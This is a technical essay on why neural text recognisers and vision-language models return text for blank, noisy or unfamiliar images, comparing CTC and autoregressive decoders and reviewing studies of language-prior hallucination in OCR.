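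The second exception arose without a deliberate attack, in a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Its estimates drifted towards the OCS when the images were blurred. When the images contained impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the estimates rose and moved away from the OCS. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A text recogniser could make the same kind of error if specks on an empty page resembled parts of letters.

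*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs produced activations closer to zero for images of house numbers than for familiar images, even with ordinary cross-entropy training. This agrees with the weaker signal that Kang and colleagues measured earlier.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a type of reversion for a different architecture, a transformer that receives a table of labelled examples and predicts the label of a new row. If the new row is so unusual that the network attends to all the examples almost equally, the network makes the same prediction for every such row. The proof assumes this almost equal attention and doesn't show that the shared prediction matches the label frequencies. The result therefore parallels the drift to a constant more closely than the drift to the OCS.

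### How both results can be true

The two results concern different changes to an image. The scaling theorem keeps the image's pattern fixed and increases its pixel values without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the pattern and kept the pixel values in their normal range.

The results are consistent with each other, as a ReLU network without biases shows. Multiplying its input by α multiplies all its logits by α. Suppose a clear digit produces a gap of 8 between the top two logits, while a strange image of similar brightness produces a gap of 0.2. The network gives the top two classes nearly equal probabilities for the strange image, as reversion to the OCS would suggest. Multiplying that image by 50 widens the gap to 10, as in the earlier example, so the top class now gets a probability close to 1. In a network with biases, the biases matter most while the signal from the image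 is weak, and the slopes matter more as it gets stronger.

Neither result gives a figure for how weak the signal is within the pixel range, which depends on the network and the image. The theorem guarantees certainty at some scale, which could be 1.5 or a million. The drift towards the OCS has known exceptions, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet predict when it will occur. They also limit their hypothesis to inputs with many dimensions, such as images. Rocha and colleagues found that ensembles of deep networks were confidently wrong far from the training data, but they tested them on a synthetic mathematical function, so their result does not contradict a hypothesis about images.

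### Confidence as a sign of unfamiliar input

If reversion to the OCS were complete, low confidence would identify every unfamiliar image. But the predictions of the digit network that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested moved only a little towards the OCS. Its average top probability was between 83% and 92% on each of the five kinds of image without MNIST digits, while the OCS for MNIST has a top probability of 11%.

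That small difference was still enough to rank most digits above most other images, so Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the top probability as a simple test for OOD inputs. It also helps find misread digits. These had an average top probability of 86%, and a correctly read digit scored higher than a misread one 97% of the time. But a top probability of 86% could come from a correctly read digit, a misread digit or a foreign letter.

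Hein and colleagues set a threshold at which their MNIST network would accept 95% of real digits, then counted how many other images it would accept.

| Input | Average top probability | Accepted as digits |
|---|---|---|
| New MNIST digits | 99.1% | 95% |
| Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 37.4% |
| Pictures of clothing | 65.4% | 12.1% |
| Grey-scale photographs | 49.2% | 0.3% |
| Smoothed noise | 46.3% | 0.0% |
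| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 100.0% |

In the first five rows, confidence falls as the images look less like digits, which is the pattern Kang and colleagues describe. The last row is an exception. A program made those images by changing each pixel of a noise image by at most 0.3, which left no visible digit but raised the network's confidence to near its maximum. A confidence threshold that rejected all the original noise would accept all the altered noise.

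Hein and colleagues' network was much less confident about smoothed noise than Hendrycks and Gimpel's was about their noise. The networks had different architectures and were tested on different noise. Hein and colleagues also penalised large weights in training, which they say is known to reduce overconfidence. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison what caused the gap in confidence. A confidence threshold that works for one recogniser may fail for another, even when both read digits almost perfectly.

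Two papers from 2026 give further reasons to expect uneven performance. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* describes earlier work that compared the same images with and without a foreign object or mark. In that work, some marks led to predictions as confident as those on familiar images, and marks that correlated with one class were especially hard to detect. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* reports that detectors can miss simple geometric structures, and attributes this to training, which compresses a network's activations into a few directions. Kang and colleagues use similar compression to explain why confidence falls on unfamiliar images. Compression may therefore make some unfamiliar images easier to detect and others harder, and a nearly blank page could be among the harder ones because it is so simple.

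### Blank images, noise and unknown scripts

Applied to the inputs that matter for text recognition, the two results have different implications, and several of these are untested.

| Input | Scaling theorem | Reversion to the OCS |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image, all pixels 0 | No prediction | Probabilities near the label frequencies |
| Blank image, all pixels 1 | No firm prediction, because certainty may come only beyond the pixel range | Probabilities near the label frequencies |
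| Noise | Confidence eventually rises with contrast | Confidence falls as noise replaces the familiar pattern |
| Unknown script | No prediction at normal contrast | Confidence somewhat lower than on known characters |

An all-zero image is the starting point of every line in the scaling theorem, and multiplying it by any factor leaves it unchanged. The network's output for this image need not be the OCS, even though only the biases contribute to that output. Kang and colleagues removed the signal at one of the final layers, whereas an all-zero image removes it at the first, so the later layers still multiply the activations that the early biases produce, as in the three-class example.

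Tests by Geng and colleagues suggest that networks often don't revert to the OCS. All three image classifiers they tested favoured certain classes on an all-zero image. If those networks learned from ImageNet, where most classes have similar numbers of images, the OCS would have been nearly even across classes. Their digit networks also give weak evidence against reversion. On digits dimmed almost to nothing, the networks with biases were 10.28% accurate. If all three training runs had always returned "1", the top digit in the OCS, accuracy would have been 11.35%, the share of ones in the test set. This evidence is weak because the MNIST digit frequencies are so close together that a slight error in the biases would put another digit on top. The output probabilities would settle the question, but accuracy figures don't reveal them.

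An all-white image lies at the bright end of the range. The scaling theorem makes high confidence plausible there but doesn't guarantee it. The only evidence near this case is the clipped noise that Hein and colleagues gave the house-number network, and it suggests high confidence. Kang and colleagues tested no blank images. Their closest test used heavily blurred faces, which have little detail, and the network's predictions for them did revert to the OCS. But blur preserves the average brightness and rough layout of a face, and the network was estimating age rather than choosing a class.

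For noise, the published results support both accounts. Noise added to photographs weakened the signal and moved predictions towards the OCS, while impulse noise on faces did the opposite. Digit networks had average top probabilities from 46% to 91%, depending on the network and the kind of noise. The top probability for a scanned empty page could fall anywhere in this range, especially after preprocessing has changed the contrast of the page's noise.

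Unknown scripts are the hardest case for a confidence threshold. Their characters have strokes of normal width and contrast, so they activate many of the features that a network learned from familiar characters. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) tested a network trained on MNIST digits with characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The network assigned a high probability to one of the ten digits for most of these characters, and a threshold strict enough to exclude them would also have rejected most real digits. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) reports a less extreme result with characters from 50 alphabets. An answer with low confidence was probably wrong, but many wrong answers had high confidence.

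These tests used small classifiers with ten possible outputs. They are evidence of how shape recognition fails on an unknown script, but they don't test how a line reader or a vision-language model determines how much text to output.

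## Why some line readers can return nothing and others cannot

A line reader takes a picture of a word or a whole line and outputs a string whose length varies with the image. Unlike a digit classifier, it can therefore return an empty string. Its design determines how easily it does so for a blank image.

Two designs are common for line readers. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) labels narrow slices of the image and then condenses the labels into text. Open-source programs such as EasyOCR and PaddleOCR use CTC by default, according to *Spanish TrOCR* (2024). An autoregressive decoder writes the text one token (a character or short group of characters) at a time until it produces a stop signal.

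### Reading a line slice by slice

*OCR model for reading Captchas* (Nain, 2020) builds a small CTC reader for the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Each image is 200 pixels wide, and the convolutional layers reduce it to 50 slices of about four pixel columns each. Recurrent layers then pass information along the line in both directions, so the scores for each slice can also depend on the other slices. For each slice, a softmax gives a probability to each of 19 characters, to a placeholder for unknown characters and to the CTC blank symbol, which means "no new character in this slice".

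The simplest decoder takes the most probable symbol in each slice, merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the CTC blank symbols. Mor and Wolf (2018), in *Confidence Prediction for Lexicon-Free OCR*, write the blank symbol as a dash and give the example "hhee--ll-lo--", which becomes "hello". The dash between the two groups of "l" stops the decoder from merging them. If the blank symbol is the most probable in all 50 slices, the decoder returns an empty string.

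The original version of CTC had no blank symbol and only merged repeats, according to the book *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks*. The same letter could not appear twice in a row, and the network had to keep outputting one character until the next one began. It also could not have returned an empty string, because merging repeats always leaves at least one character.

### A blank image in 50 slices

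Suppose a CTC reader receives a blank image and gives the blank symbol a probability of 0.95 in each of 50 slices. CTC treats the slices as independent once the network has processed the image, so the probability of any path through them is the product of its 50 symbol probabilities. The all-blank path has probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077.

The simplest decoder picks the most likely symbol in each slice and ignores the path's low overall probability of 0.077. The blank has a probability of 0.95 in every slice, more than any character can have, so the decoder returns the empty string. With 100 slices, the path's probability would fall to 0.006, and the output would still be empty.

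Some decoders add up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to the same text. Only one path leads to the empty string, but many lead to "A", because the "A" can occupy any slice or any run of neighbouring slices. The result then depends on how the remaining 0.05 in each slice is distributed:

| Text | All of the 0.05 on "A" | The 0.05 spread evenly over 20 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Empty string | 0.077 | 0.077 |
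| "A" | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| "AA" | 0.28 | 0.0006 |

A decoder that adds up paths would return "AA" if the network scores the same letter slightly higher everywhere, and the empty string if it doesn't. The book describes the same conflict as a weakness of the simplest decoder, which can miss a real letter that gets only a weak score in each of several consecutive slices, but that weakness leads to the correct answer on a blank image.

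The book also describes a decoder that restricts the output to dictionary words. It keeps a running score for each word and picks the word with the best score at the last slice. The decoder therefore returns at least one word for any image, even if the network favours the blank symbol in every slice.

A single slice can produce a false character. If a speck of dust raises the score of "i" above that of the blank symbol in one slice, the simplest decoder returns "i". If every slice had an independent 1% chance of such an error, 39% of blank images would yield some text. On a perfectly uniform image, however, the convolutional layers compute the same values for all slices away from the edges, so errors would not be independent. If "l" scored highest in all these slices, the decoder would merge them into a single "l", unless the recurrent layers made the scores differ along the line.

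### How ordinary lines teach the CTC blank symbol

Most pictures of text lines contain margins and gaps between letters. A CTC reader can give these slices the blank symbol and still produce the right transcription. *Towards End-to-end Handwritten Document Recognition* (2022) extends CTC to blocks of several lines, where the blank symbol also fills the space between lines. Even a training set with no blank images therefore contains many patches of empty paper for which the blank symbol is a suitable answer.

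The loss does not explicitly require the network to fill gaps with blank symbols. It is minus the logarithm of the total probability of all paths that lead to the correct transcription, so a path that repeats "h" until the next letter counts as much as one that puts blank symbols in between. Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2021) explain in *Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?* why training usually favors the blank symbol anyway. Their simplest example is an input of five slices with the transcription "a". Fifteen paths lead to it, each with one unbroken run of "a" and blank symbols in the other slices. Of the 75 slices in these paths, 40 hold the blank symbol and 35 hold "a". If the input has 50 slices, the blank symbol's share rises from 53% to 65%.

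Zeyer and colleagues then consider a network that ignores its input and has only output biases, which are the same for every slice. At the start, all symbols are equally probable, so every valid path has equal weight. The blank symbol is the most common symbol across those paths, so the first step of gradient descent raises its bias. Paths with many blank symbols now have more weight, so the next step raises the bias again. In the five-slice example, the blank symbol's probability settles at about 0.72. They point out that the output biases of an ordinary network receive the same kind of gradient.

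This preference can become too strong. Another proof concerns a one-layer network whose input marks exactly which slices belong to the letter. Although this makes the task very easy, gradient descent from an even start leads the network to choose the blank symbol everywhere, so it never reads the letter. Larger networks do learn to read, but they still give most of their probability to the blank symbol, a pattern that *Analyzing the Importance of Blank for CTC-Based Knowledge Distillation* (2025) calls well known in speech recognition.

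The training log that Nain published fits this account. For about the first ten passes through the training data, the loss stayed between 16.3 and 16.4. If every label has five characters and all 19 characters are equally common, a network that ignores the image and gives the same output in every slice can reach a loss of about 16.4 at best. It does so by giving the blank symbol a probability of 0.9 and dividing the rest evenly among the characters. The reader therefore probably learned this constant output before it learned to read.

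That output is the CTC counterpart of a classifier's optimal constant solution (OCS). The simplest decoder turns it into an empty string, even though no training label is empty. Kang and colleagues often observed that unfamiliar inputs pushed the outputs of other networks towards the OCS. If a blank image does the same to a CTC reader, the reader will correctly return an empty string.

A network that can track position along the line can reach a lower loss with the same output for every image than one that cannot. If it ignored the image and always placed its five characters in the same five slices, it could reach a loss of 14.7, and it would return five characters for a blank image. The recurrent layers make this possible because they can carry information about how far a slice is from the edge. Training images with a fixed layout, such as dates in the boxes of a form, might encourage it.

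A CTC reader might also return text for a blank image for other reasons. Every gap in the training lines had ink nearby, and the recurrent layers may rely on that ink to recognise the gap. If the character list includes a space, wide gaps teach the reader to output a space, and a blank image could yield one too. Preprocessing that amplifies the noise on an empty page also produces slices unlike the gaps in ordinary lines. Training on gaps is therefore a good reason to expect empty output from a CTC reader, but not a guarantee of it.

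### An end token that never comes first

An autoregressive decoder stops by producing an end-of-sequence token and has no slices to delete. *What Is Wrong With Scene Text Recognition Model Comparisons?* (2019) gives both designs the same 36 letters and digits. The CTC version adds the blank symbol and the autoregressive version adds the end token, so each has 37 possible outputs. But the blank symbol can occur in any slice, including the first, while the end token occurs once per transcription, after the last character.

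For a text of m tokens, the probability that the decoder assigns to the whole text is

p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(end | x, y₁, …, yₘ)

where x is the image and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens. To return the empty string, the decoder must produce the end token at the first step. If no transcription in the training set is empty, the correct first token is always something else. With ordinary cross-entropy, every training example therefore lowers the first-step logit of the end token, in proportion to the probability the decoder currently gives it. No example raises that logit for a blank image, unless developers add blank images with empty transcriptions.

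Reversion to a constant would make an autoregressive decoder less likely to return nothing. At the first step, a decoder that ignored the image would learn how often each token begins a transcription. No transcription begins with the end token, so the decoder would learn a frequency of 0 for it. The same reversion that leads a CTC reader to return an empty string would lead an autoregressive decoder to start writing with a common first token.

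In practice, the probability of the end token does not fall to 0. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) measured it in translation models, which use the same kind of decoder but take a sentence instead of an image. Even after every pair with an empty sentence was removed from the European training data, the German-to-English model gave the end token a probability of about 1 in 7,600 at the first step, compared with about 1 in 900 billion for the least likely token.

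Shi and colleagues traced the difference to the use of one end token for sentences of every length. The decoder scores each token by multiplying its current internal state by that token's vector. Training adjusts the end token's vector to score highly at the end of each sentence, which also raises its score somewhat at the first step. When Shi and colleagues gave each sentence length its own end token, the probability of ending at the first step fell almost to that of the least likely token. It also fell when they removed sentence pairs with unusual lengths, so that source length predicted translation length more closely. A picture of a line usually shows fairly clearly how long its text is, which should make a line reader even less likely to stop at the first step.

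A decoder that picks the most probable token at each step will almost never choose an option with a probability of 1 in 7,600. But many programs use beam search, which keeps several partial texts and returns the finished text with the best total score. A text's probability is a product that gains a factor with each token, so a long sentence has many factors and the empty string has only one. In the German-to-English model, a correct translation has an average log-probability of −0.40 per token, so one with 20 tokens scores −8.0 and narrowly beats the empty string at −8.94, but a longer one can lose. With a beam of 512 candidates, the model returned nothing for 43% of the test sentences.

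Label smoothing, which trains the network to leave a little probability on every wrong token, increased that share to 52.5%. It makes long correct sentences less probable overall, and *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) found that it usually makes the empty string outscore the chosen translation more often. *Handwritten Text Recognition of Historical Manuscripts Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) used the same technique to train a line reader. Label smoothing gives the end token a tiny positive target at the first step, but the target is the same whether or not the image contains text.

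An autoregressive reader could still learn to stop correctly on blank images without training on any. It learns to produce the end token when no unread ink remains in a line. A blank image has no unread ink from the start, so a decoder that relied only on this rule would stop at once. But a decoder could equally have learned to stop only when no unread ink remains and it has already written something. Both rules fit all the training lines, so the training loss doesn't favor either. At least some large models can return nothing, as dots.ocr did for many of the rare-script images, although those images contained text.

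### A blank image read as ",9)_.7%"

TrOCR is a widely used line reader with an autoregressive decoder. According to *Extending TrOCR for Text Localization-Free OCR of Full-Page Scanned Receipt Images* (2022), it resizes the line image to 384 by 384 pixels and divides it into 576 patches. One transformer encodes the patches, and a second, which started as a language model, generates the text. Its developers first trained it on 684 million lines of text from PDF files, each of which presumably contained something to read.

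A user of an online developer forum reported that a TrOCR model they had trained further on their own data returned ",9)_.7%" for a blank image, and their program showed a confidence of 0.9678. They said the original model also always returned some text for blank images. This is one user's report, without the image, the training data or the full settings, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

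The confidence of 0.9678 is probably an average probability per token, not the probability of the whole text. The user calculated it by raising e to the sequence score from Hugging Face's software. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Generation*, beam search divides the log-probability of the text by its length raised to a chosen power, which is 1 by default. A code example in the forum thread *How to get 'sequences_scores' from 'scores' in 'generate()' method* does the same calculation. With the default setting, the confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

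The text has seven characters. If each character was one token and the end token counts as the eighth, the probability of the whole text is 0.9678⁸, or 0.77. If the user had set the power to 2, the same confidence would correspond to a probability of 0.12.

Even 0.77 is remarkably high for one particular string of digits and punctuation. A product of probabilities cannot exceed any of its factors, so the first token had a probability of at least 0.77, which left at most 0.23 for the end token at that step. If the default setting applied, this decoder put most of its probability on one first token, whereas it would have spread it over many if it had reverted to their frequencies in ordinary text. The string isn't fluent either, so the language prior (discussed in the next section) doesn't obviously explain it. The further training may have made such strings common, but the report doesn't include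 enough detail to check.

A decoder can also become confident after an unsure start because each new token depends on the earlier ones. In a CTC reader, by contrast, the choice of symbol in one slice has no direct effect on the others. The attention decoder described in *Using Human Psychophysics to Evaluate Generalization in Scene Text Recognition Models* (2020) receives the previous character as an input at every step. TrOCR likewise bases each token on the image and the text it has already written, as *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains.

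On a blank image, a decoder trained on printed years and dates might start with "1" at a probability of only 0.40. In the training data, "9" usually followed an initial "1", so the decoder could then give "9" a probability of 0.95 without any evidence from the image. It cannot delete the "1", and it never had to recover from an unsupported first token during training, because the text written so far was always correct.

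Averaging over tokens then hides the first token's low probability. If four more tokens follow at 0.95 each, the average is 0.80. If 19 more follow at 0.95, the average is 0.91, although the probability of the whole text is only 0.15. A longer invented text can therefore get a higher confidence score than a shorter one. The probability of the first token, or of the end token at the first step, would be a better sign that the image is blank, and a program can read both before the decoder has written anything.

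No published study appears to have measured how often CTC and autoregressive readers return text for empty image crops. The reasons to expect CTC to do better are its training signal, the proofs by Zeyer and colleagues, and the worked examples above. A simple, direct test would be to train both designs on the same lines with the same image layers, then run them on empty margins cut from real scans.

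### Text detectors as gatekeepers

TrOCR accepts only pictures of single lines, so another program has to find the lines on a page first. NVIDIA's documentation page *Optical Character Recognition* describes such a pipeline. A detector called OCDNet draws a box or polygon around each piece of text in a photograph, and a CTC reader called OCRNet reads the contents. If the detector finds no text, the pipeline returns nothing, whether or not the reader itself could have returned an empty string.

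A detector has also probably been trained on far more examples of missing text than a reader has. Most of a street photograph is wall, road or sky, and the detector learns not to draw boxes there. But this training may not transfer to other material. NVIDIA trained OCDNet only on street-view images and warns that other uses might require further training. Such a detector could mistake foxing on old paper or a coffee ring for writing.

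The detector filters out most blank images, so the textless crops that reach the reader mostly contain dark marks that resemble text, such as stains. These are harder than blank images because the marks can activate features the reader learned from letters. An autoregressive reader has no training examples in which it should stop immediately, and a CTC reader has learned to use the blank symbol for empty paper rather than for dark marks.

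Mor and Wolf encountered this problem with a million scans of printed dollar amounts, cropped automatically from real documents. Some of the crops were faulty, and the correct response was to reject them. Their CTC reader transcribed 99.75% of the valid crops correctly. When they counted every faulty crop as an error, its accuracy fell to 96.75%, which implies that about 3% of the crops were faulty. They do not report how many of those were empty.

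They first tried the CTC probability of the output as a confidence score. It scored only 0.54 at separating good readings from misreadings and faulty crops, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. One reason is that this probability tends to fall as the image gets wider, just as the probability of the all-blank path above fell from 0.077 to 0.006 when the number of slices doubled.

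Comparing the two most probable texts worked much better. Mor and Wolf define the confidence as 1 − p₂/p₁, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the best text and the runner-up. In the worked example with the remaining probability spread over 20 characters, the empty string has a probability of 0.077 and a single letter 0.01, so the confidence is 0.87. On the dollar amounts, this measure scored 0.987. A separate branch of the network, trained to predict misreadings and to recognise faulty crops from labelled examples, scored 0.998. Without the faulty crops, the branch scored 0.978, below the comparison's 0.987.

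## Why document models write fluent text that is not on the page

Many recent document models have no separate text detector. A single autoregressive decoder transcribes the whole page from an image, so an empty or unreadable page reaches the decoder directly. The decoder often writes fluent text anyway, and the training loss explains much of this.

### What a decoder learns when the image does not help

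A decoder's probability for a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on the image x and on all earlier tokens. The cross-entropy loss for one page is therefore the sum of their negative logarithms:

−Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Now suppose the image carries no information, so that x does not change the chance of any text. The decoder has only the earlier tokens to go on. Take all the places in the training texts that follow the same beginning. The decoder has to give the same probabilities at every one of them, just like a classifier that cannot see its input. The loss is then smallest when the probabilities equal the frequencies:

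p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) = (texts that begin y₁, …, yₜ) / (texts that begin y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

When the image is uninformative, a decoder minimises its loss by acting as a language model of its training text, predicting each token from the ones before it. These predictions are its language prior, the probabilities it assigns to text before the image has any influence.

Suppose that of 100 training lines, 50 are "Dear Sir", 30 are "Dear Madam" and 20 are "Invoice", with each word as one token. Without information from the image, the best first-token probabilities are 0.8 for "Dear" and 0.2 for "Invoice". After "Dear", they are 0.625 for "Sir" and 0.375 for "Madam". A decoder that picks the most probable token each time writes "Dear Sir" and then stops. It cannot return an empty line, because no training line is empty.

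A character classifier trained on the same lines, one letter at a time, learns only how often each letter occurs. The most common letter is "a", with 18% of the total when capitals and lowercase are counted together. Given five blank boxes, the classifier would return "aaaaa" if it fell back on these frequencies, or a jumble if noise in the boxes changed which letter scored highest. It picks each letter independently, so its output looks like stray characters, while the decoder's output looks like writing because each token depends on the ones before it.

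The decoder's frequencies correspond to the optimal constant solution (OCS) of a classifier, with a separate constant for each possible beginning of the text. Kang and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs often push predictions towards the OCS. If this also holds for document models, they should act like language models when given a blank page. This is an inference, because Kang and colleagues did not test networks that write text token by token. The derivation also concerns a decoder that cannot see its image, and a decoder trained only on pages with text could respond differently when it receives a white page.

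A VLM's prior also comes from text that never accompanied an image. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) write in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* that a typical VLM joins a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model. The language model could continue a letter or a contract before it processed its first image. The researchers expect further training on documents to weaken this prior without removing it.

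### How the prior competes with the image

Most images carry some information about their text, so the decoder has to combine it with the prior. An ideal reader would compare two possible transcriptions using Bayes' rule, which multiplies their prior odds by how many times more likely the image is under one than under the other. This rule gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, so training pushes a decoder towards it, though a real network only approximates it.

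Suppose "harbour" is 10,000 times as common in the training text as the misspelling "harbuor", and a page contains the misspelling:

| State of the image | Odds from the image | Combined odds |
|---|---|---|
| Illegible | Even | 10,000 to 1 for "harbour" |
| Blurred | 100 to 1 for "harbuor" | 100 to 1 for "harbour" |
| Sharp | 1,000,000 to 1 for "harbuor" | 100 to 1 for "harbuor" |

The ideal reader relies entirely on its prior when an image is illegible, and when an image is blurred, the prior can outweigh evidence for the right answer. Its guess is still the best bet in both cases, because far more blurred words are "harbour" than "harbuor". A reader with sharper vision would make fewer such errors even with the same prior.

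### Invented words in a Uruguayan archive

Gardella and colleagues studied an archive of over 3 million microfilmed pages, mainly from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Such errors can matter a great deal there because the archive is a source for human rights investigations. The team tested 17 systems on 175 pages, scanned in pure black and white with heavy noise. Four of the systems were traditional OCR, ten were VLMs made for reading documents, and three were general-purpose VLMs.

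Their main measure was the character error rate. It is the number of characters that one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. The results for some of the systems were:

| System | Type | Mean error rate | Median error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | General VLM | 11.17% | 1.72% |
| Surya-OCR | Document VLM | 8.87% | 4.00% |
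| DeepSeek-OCR2 | Document VLM | 22.45% | 6.20% |
| DocTR | Traditional | 10.23% | 5.74% |
| PP-OCRv5 | Traditional | 10.87% | 8.18% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 20.92% | 11.86% |

Qwen 3.6 had a median character error rate of 1.72%, less than a third of the median for DocTR, the best traditional system. But its mean was 11.17%, so the worse half of its pages must have averaged over 20%. DocTR had a lower mean character error rate than Qwen's reasoning mode and eight of the ten document VLMs, so Gardella and colleagues' summary that VLMs consistently had lower error rates doesn't hold for every measure. It holds better for whole words, where the mean error rate was 31.43% for DocTR and 15.12% for Qwen's reasoning mode.

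Gardella and colleagues show VLM output for one damaged region that contained no recoverable text. Most of these models wrote plausible words there, and the words differed between models. Some models invented text even when the prompt told them not to and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. Only models that accept free instructions received this prompt, and the rest ran with their built-in ones.

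Gardella and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that the words came from language priors. If the visible strokes had determined the output, the models should have produced similar words, or at least words of similar shape. Different words are what we should expect if each model relied on its own prior, because the models learned from different text. But agreement would not have proved that the words came from the page, since models trained on similar text can share a prior.

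Another possible explanation is that different image encoders find different chance patterns in the same noise, and each decoder builds a word around them. Giving one model many patches of similar noise would help to separate the explanations. If it wrote the same words every time, they would probably come from the prior alone, while words that changed with the patch would show that the noise had some influence.

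Surya-OCR's errors are easier to trace to training. It often produced English words where the print was ambiguous, even though the archive is in Spanish. Nothing on a Spanish page would make English words more likely, so the preference probably comes from its training text.

Some changes affected clearly legible text. Models added names to lists of people and replaced one person or country with another. They also corrected spelling, but not consistently. Qwen 3.6 changed "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but left "permamentes" alone. A wrong country name may alter only a few characters and so barely raise the error rate. Gardella and colleagues present these changes as examples and do not count them, so their frequency remains unknown.

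### Altered words on legible pages

Researchers can measure how strongly the prior influences a model's output by altering words so that the prior makes the correct transcription unlikely. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this for CHAOS-Bench, a test they introduced in *HunyuanOCR-1.5*. They took pages from academic papers and changed one character in each of two or three words per page, keeping only changes that produced meaningless words. An altered word counts as preserved if it appears in the output as a whole word, ignoring capitalization.

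The score for page i is the share of its altered words that survive, and the final score is the average over all N pages:

Score = (1/N) Σᵢ (altered words preserved on page i / altered words on page i)

As percentages, the scores were:

| Model | Altered words preserved |
|---|---|
| dots.ocr | 3.02% |
| GLM-OCR | 5.75% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 5.95% |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 6.33% |
| MinerU2.5Pro | 6.33% |
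| HunyuanOCR-1.5 | 14.15% |

The best model, whose developers also made the test, preserved only about one altered word in seven. The score counts any misreading of an altered word as a failure, so it doesn't show how many words the models changed back to the original. Li and colleagues report no scores for traditional OCR systems or for unaltered words on the same pages.

Lee and colleagues found much higher survival rates with a similar test, FaithC4. They changed about 5% of the characters in English, Chinese and Korean web text and rendered it as 1,455 pages. One version shuffled the inner letters of a word, so that "standard" became "sdanartd", another substituted letters of similar shape, and a third used random letters. On scrambled English words, DeepSeek-OCR-2 had an error rate of 5.95% and MinerU2.5-Pro 1.15%, so roughly 94% and 99% of the altered words survived, compared with 6.33%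 for both models in CHAOS-Bench.

Part of the gap may come from the size of the change, since a word with one wrong letter is still very close to a real word and the prior has an obvious replacement for it. That alone hardly seems enough to explain a drop from 99% to 6%. General misreading is an unlikely cause, since DeepSeek-OCR 2 had a text error of about 5% on another document benchmark that Li and colleagues used. The difference could come from how they edited the images, or from the models splitting words with hyphens or formatting marks, which would make those words fail the whole-word match. Scores for unaltered words would help settle this. For now, CHAOS-Bench is better evidence of how these models rank than of how often they rewrite text.

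Lee and colleagues also sorted the errors on scrambled words. Tesseract and DocTR never restored the original word. The document VLM olmOCR-2 did so in 58.63% of cases, and the general VLM Qwen3.5-4B in 27.35%. They describe these figures as shares of all altered words, but the figures appear to be shares of the errors. If so, olmOCR-2 restored only about 3% of all scrambled words, since it got 4.81% of them wrong.

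Across the 15 systems, altered text affected traditional OCR least and general-purpose VLMs usually most. Lee and colleagues attribute this order to the strength of each system's prior, which they did not measure separately. Gemini-3-Flash is an exception, a general-purpose VLM that restored none of the scrambled words. Its word error rate on English pages rose by at most 0.23 percentage points, about as little as for traditional OCR. A strong prior therefore doesn't have to override legible text. By the odds calculation above, extracting detail from the image more accurately would be enough to prevent this, though Lee and colleagues did not test whether it explains Gemini's result.

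They also asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read one highlighted word on each of 500 English pages, where the word had been altered. The model returned the original word in 4.9% of cases when its letters had been scrambled, in 6.0% when letters had been replaced with similar-looking ones, and never when the word had been replaced with random letters. This fits the competition between image and prior, because a random string doesn't closely resemble any real word. Of the 20 scrambled words that the model read as the original, 19 were among the quarter of scrambled words whose last-layer activations differed least from those for the original word.

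The altered letters affected the model's internal computation. Some layers gave the part of the image with a scrambled word up to 2.14 times as much attention as they gave the original. The model still sometimes output the original word, restoring 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. Lee and colleagues describe this as a sharp cut-off, but 20 words are too few to place one precisely.

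Altered words also led to errors elsewhere on the page. In the full-page test, Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.40% of words on clean pages. On pages with scrambled words, it misread 2.93% of the words that were still intact. Tesseract's error rate rose only from 0.40% to 0.57%. A plausible cause is that the VLM's decoder relies on earlier tokens, so a strange word changes the context for everything it writes afterward.

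### Text returned for images without any

In two threads on the user forum of OCR.space, an online OCR service, customers describe invented text that they came across by chance. In one, *Engine 3 returns generated-looking text for images with no visible text*, a customer ran two of the service's engines on an image with no visible text. Engine 2 returned nothing, as the customer expected, but Engine 3 returned several sentences, starting with "Watermarks should be wrapped in brackets." The service marked the result as a success, so the customer's software could not detect the error.

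The customer got the same kind of output from the lower half of the image, and from copies of it that were grey, blurred, mirrored or half the size. Other crops and a plain white image timed out without returning text. The report is therefore evidence about pictures without text but not about blank pages.

Engine 3 may have copied this output from its own prompt rather than generated it from the prior, because the text reads like formatting instructions that a developer would give a VLM. The decoder receives the prompt as part of its context, so it can copy fluent text from it without visual evidence. The company confirmed the problem and referred to hallucinations in OCR based on large language models.

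The second thread, *Weird result from image*, contains a clearer example of invented text. A customer submitted a picture of a seal and received a paragraph advertising an estate agency in Calgary, Canada, none of which was in the image. The customer mentioned some characters in a corner, but they can hardly account for a full advertisement. Such paragraphs are common on the web, where language models get much of their training text. The company replied that Engines 1 and 2 are classic OCR and that Engine 3 is based on a large language model.

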